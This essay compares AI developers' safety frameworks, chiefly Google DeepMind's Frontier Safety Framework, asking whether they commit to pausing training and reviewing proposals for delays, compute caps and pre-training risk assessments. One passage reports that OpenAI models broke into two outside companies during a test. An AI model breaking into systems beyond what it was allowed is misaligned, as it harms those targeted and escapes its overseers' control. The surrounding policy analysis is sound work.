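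Under the 2025 edition of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, the company would likewise stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold. But that edition covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so skill at AI research alone wouldn't trigger a stop.

Google made a similar promise in version 1.0. If a model set off an alert before suitable mitigations were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, a pause was only something a response plan "may" involve, and version 3.1 doesn't mention it. The original promise was not strong, since Google could choose the other protocols instead, but in making it Google recognised that stopping development might be the right response to an alert.

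### Pausing training or gating use

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, objected to the lack of commitments as soon as the first edition came out. In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), Stein-Perlman complained that Google hadn't tied specific mitigations to specific test results, and had described what it aimed to do rather than what it would do.

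Part of this criticism is out of date, because Google has since added recommended security levels and safety cases. But Google is still no more obliged to stop training than it was before. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* identifies the tracked levels and level 2+ security as the main changes in the latest edition, and neither would prevent Google from starting its next run.

Google could defend this by arguing that training a model harms hardly anyone. A file of weights in a data centre can't sabotage research or help a terrorist until somebody runs it. Google also has to train a model before it can test it and find out which safeguards work. If it controls who can use the model and for what, it can learn about the risks while avoiding most of them.

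*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a more technical argument for leaving training alone. It proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, for each checkpoint it wants to use, then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. Blocking it would also create an "algorithmic overhang", in which methods keep improving while training is paused and the next model makes a bigger jump. Lifland's low estimate for Anthropic's delay is consistent with this worry.

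Competition may also discourage Google from delaying a training run. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, warns that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. If Google alone stopped training, automated AI research might arrive only slightly later, with Google no longer able to influence how it happened.

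I find the argument about rivals stronger than the claim that training is harmless. OpenAI's models broke into two outside companies during a test, when nobody had released them for that purpose. A test in the middle of training might not count as an internal deployment at Google. A model in training can also act on computer systems if its exercises involve using tools, and keeping employees from using the model wouldn't prevent that kind of accident.

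The claim is also weakest for AI research. The danger of a model that could help make a bioweapon is that somebody will use it to make one, but the danger of a model that can build better AI comes largely from the better AI, which Google builds through training. Exempting training from this threshold's mitigations therefore exempts the step that the threshold is meant to warn about.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues more broadly against relying on reviews before deployment. Even a perfect test for dangerous deployments wouldn't be enough, because thieves could steal a company's research methods even if it deployed nothing. Relying on such a test might also make the company stop too late. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be worse than the driver thinks. A promise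 to stop later is also hard for rivals to believe, whereas stopping now shows that the company is serious because it requires a sacrifice.

Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers will have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to say yes. I expect that pressure to be greatest just after an expensive training run, when a company has a finished model and competitors are about to release theirs. Saying no would be easier before the company has spent the money. Westover also concedes that reviewers could hold up development for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

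Critics of Google's approach want different alternatives. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume slowly if the talks fail. This partly answers the point about rivals, because the pause is meant to get them to slow down too and wouldn't continue regardless of what they do. The plan still requires a government to act, which Google can't bring about by rewriting its framework.

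Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a rapid, runaway increase in AI capabilities, by a year. That is far more than anyone expects from a six-week delay or a two-month wait, because a cap slows both experiments and training, and researchers can't get around it by switching to an older model.

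Amodei proposes that companies complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model, covering its alignment, monitoring and security. Google could add this to its framework, which currently exempts training, without committing to a full pause or a delay of any set length. It would then have to decide before pretraining whether its security was ready for the model it hoped to get. At that point, a delay of a few weeks could still prevent poorly protected weights from being created.
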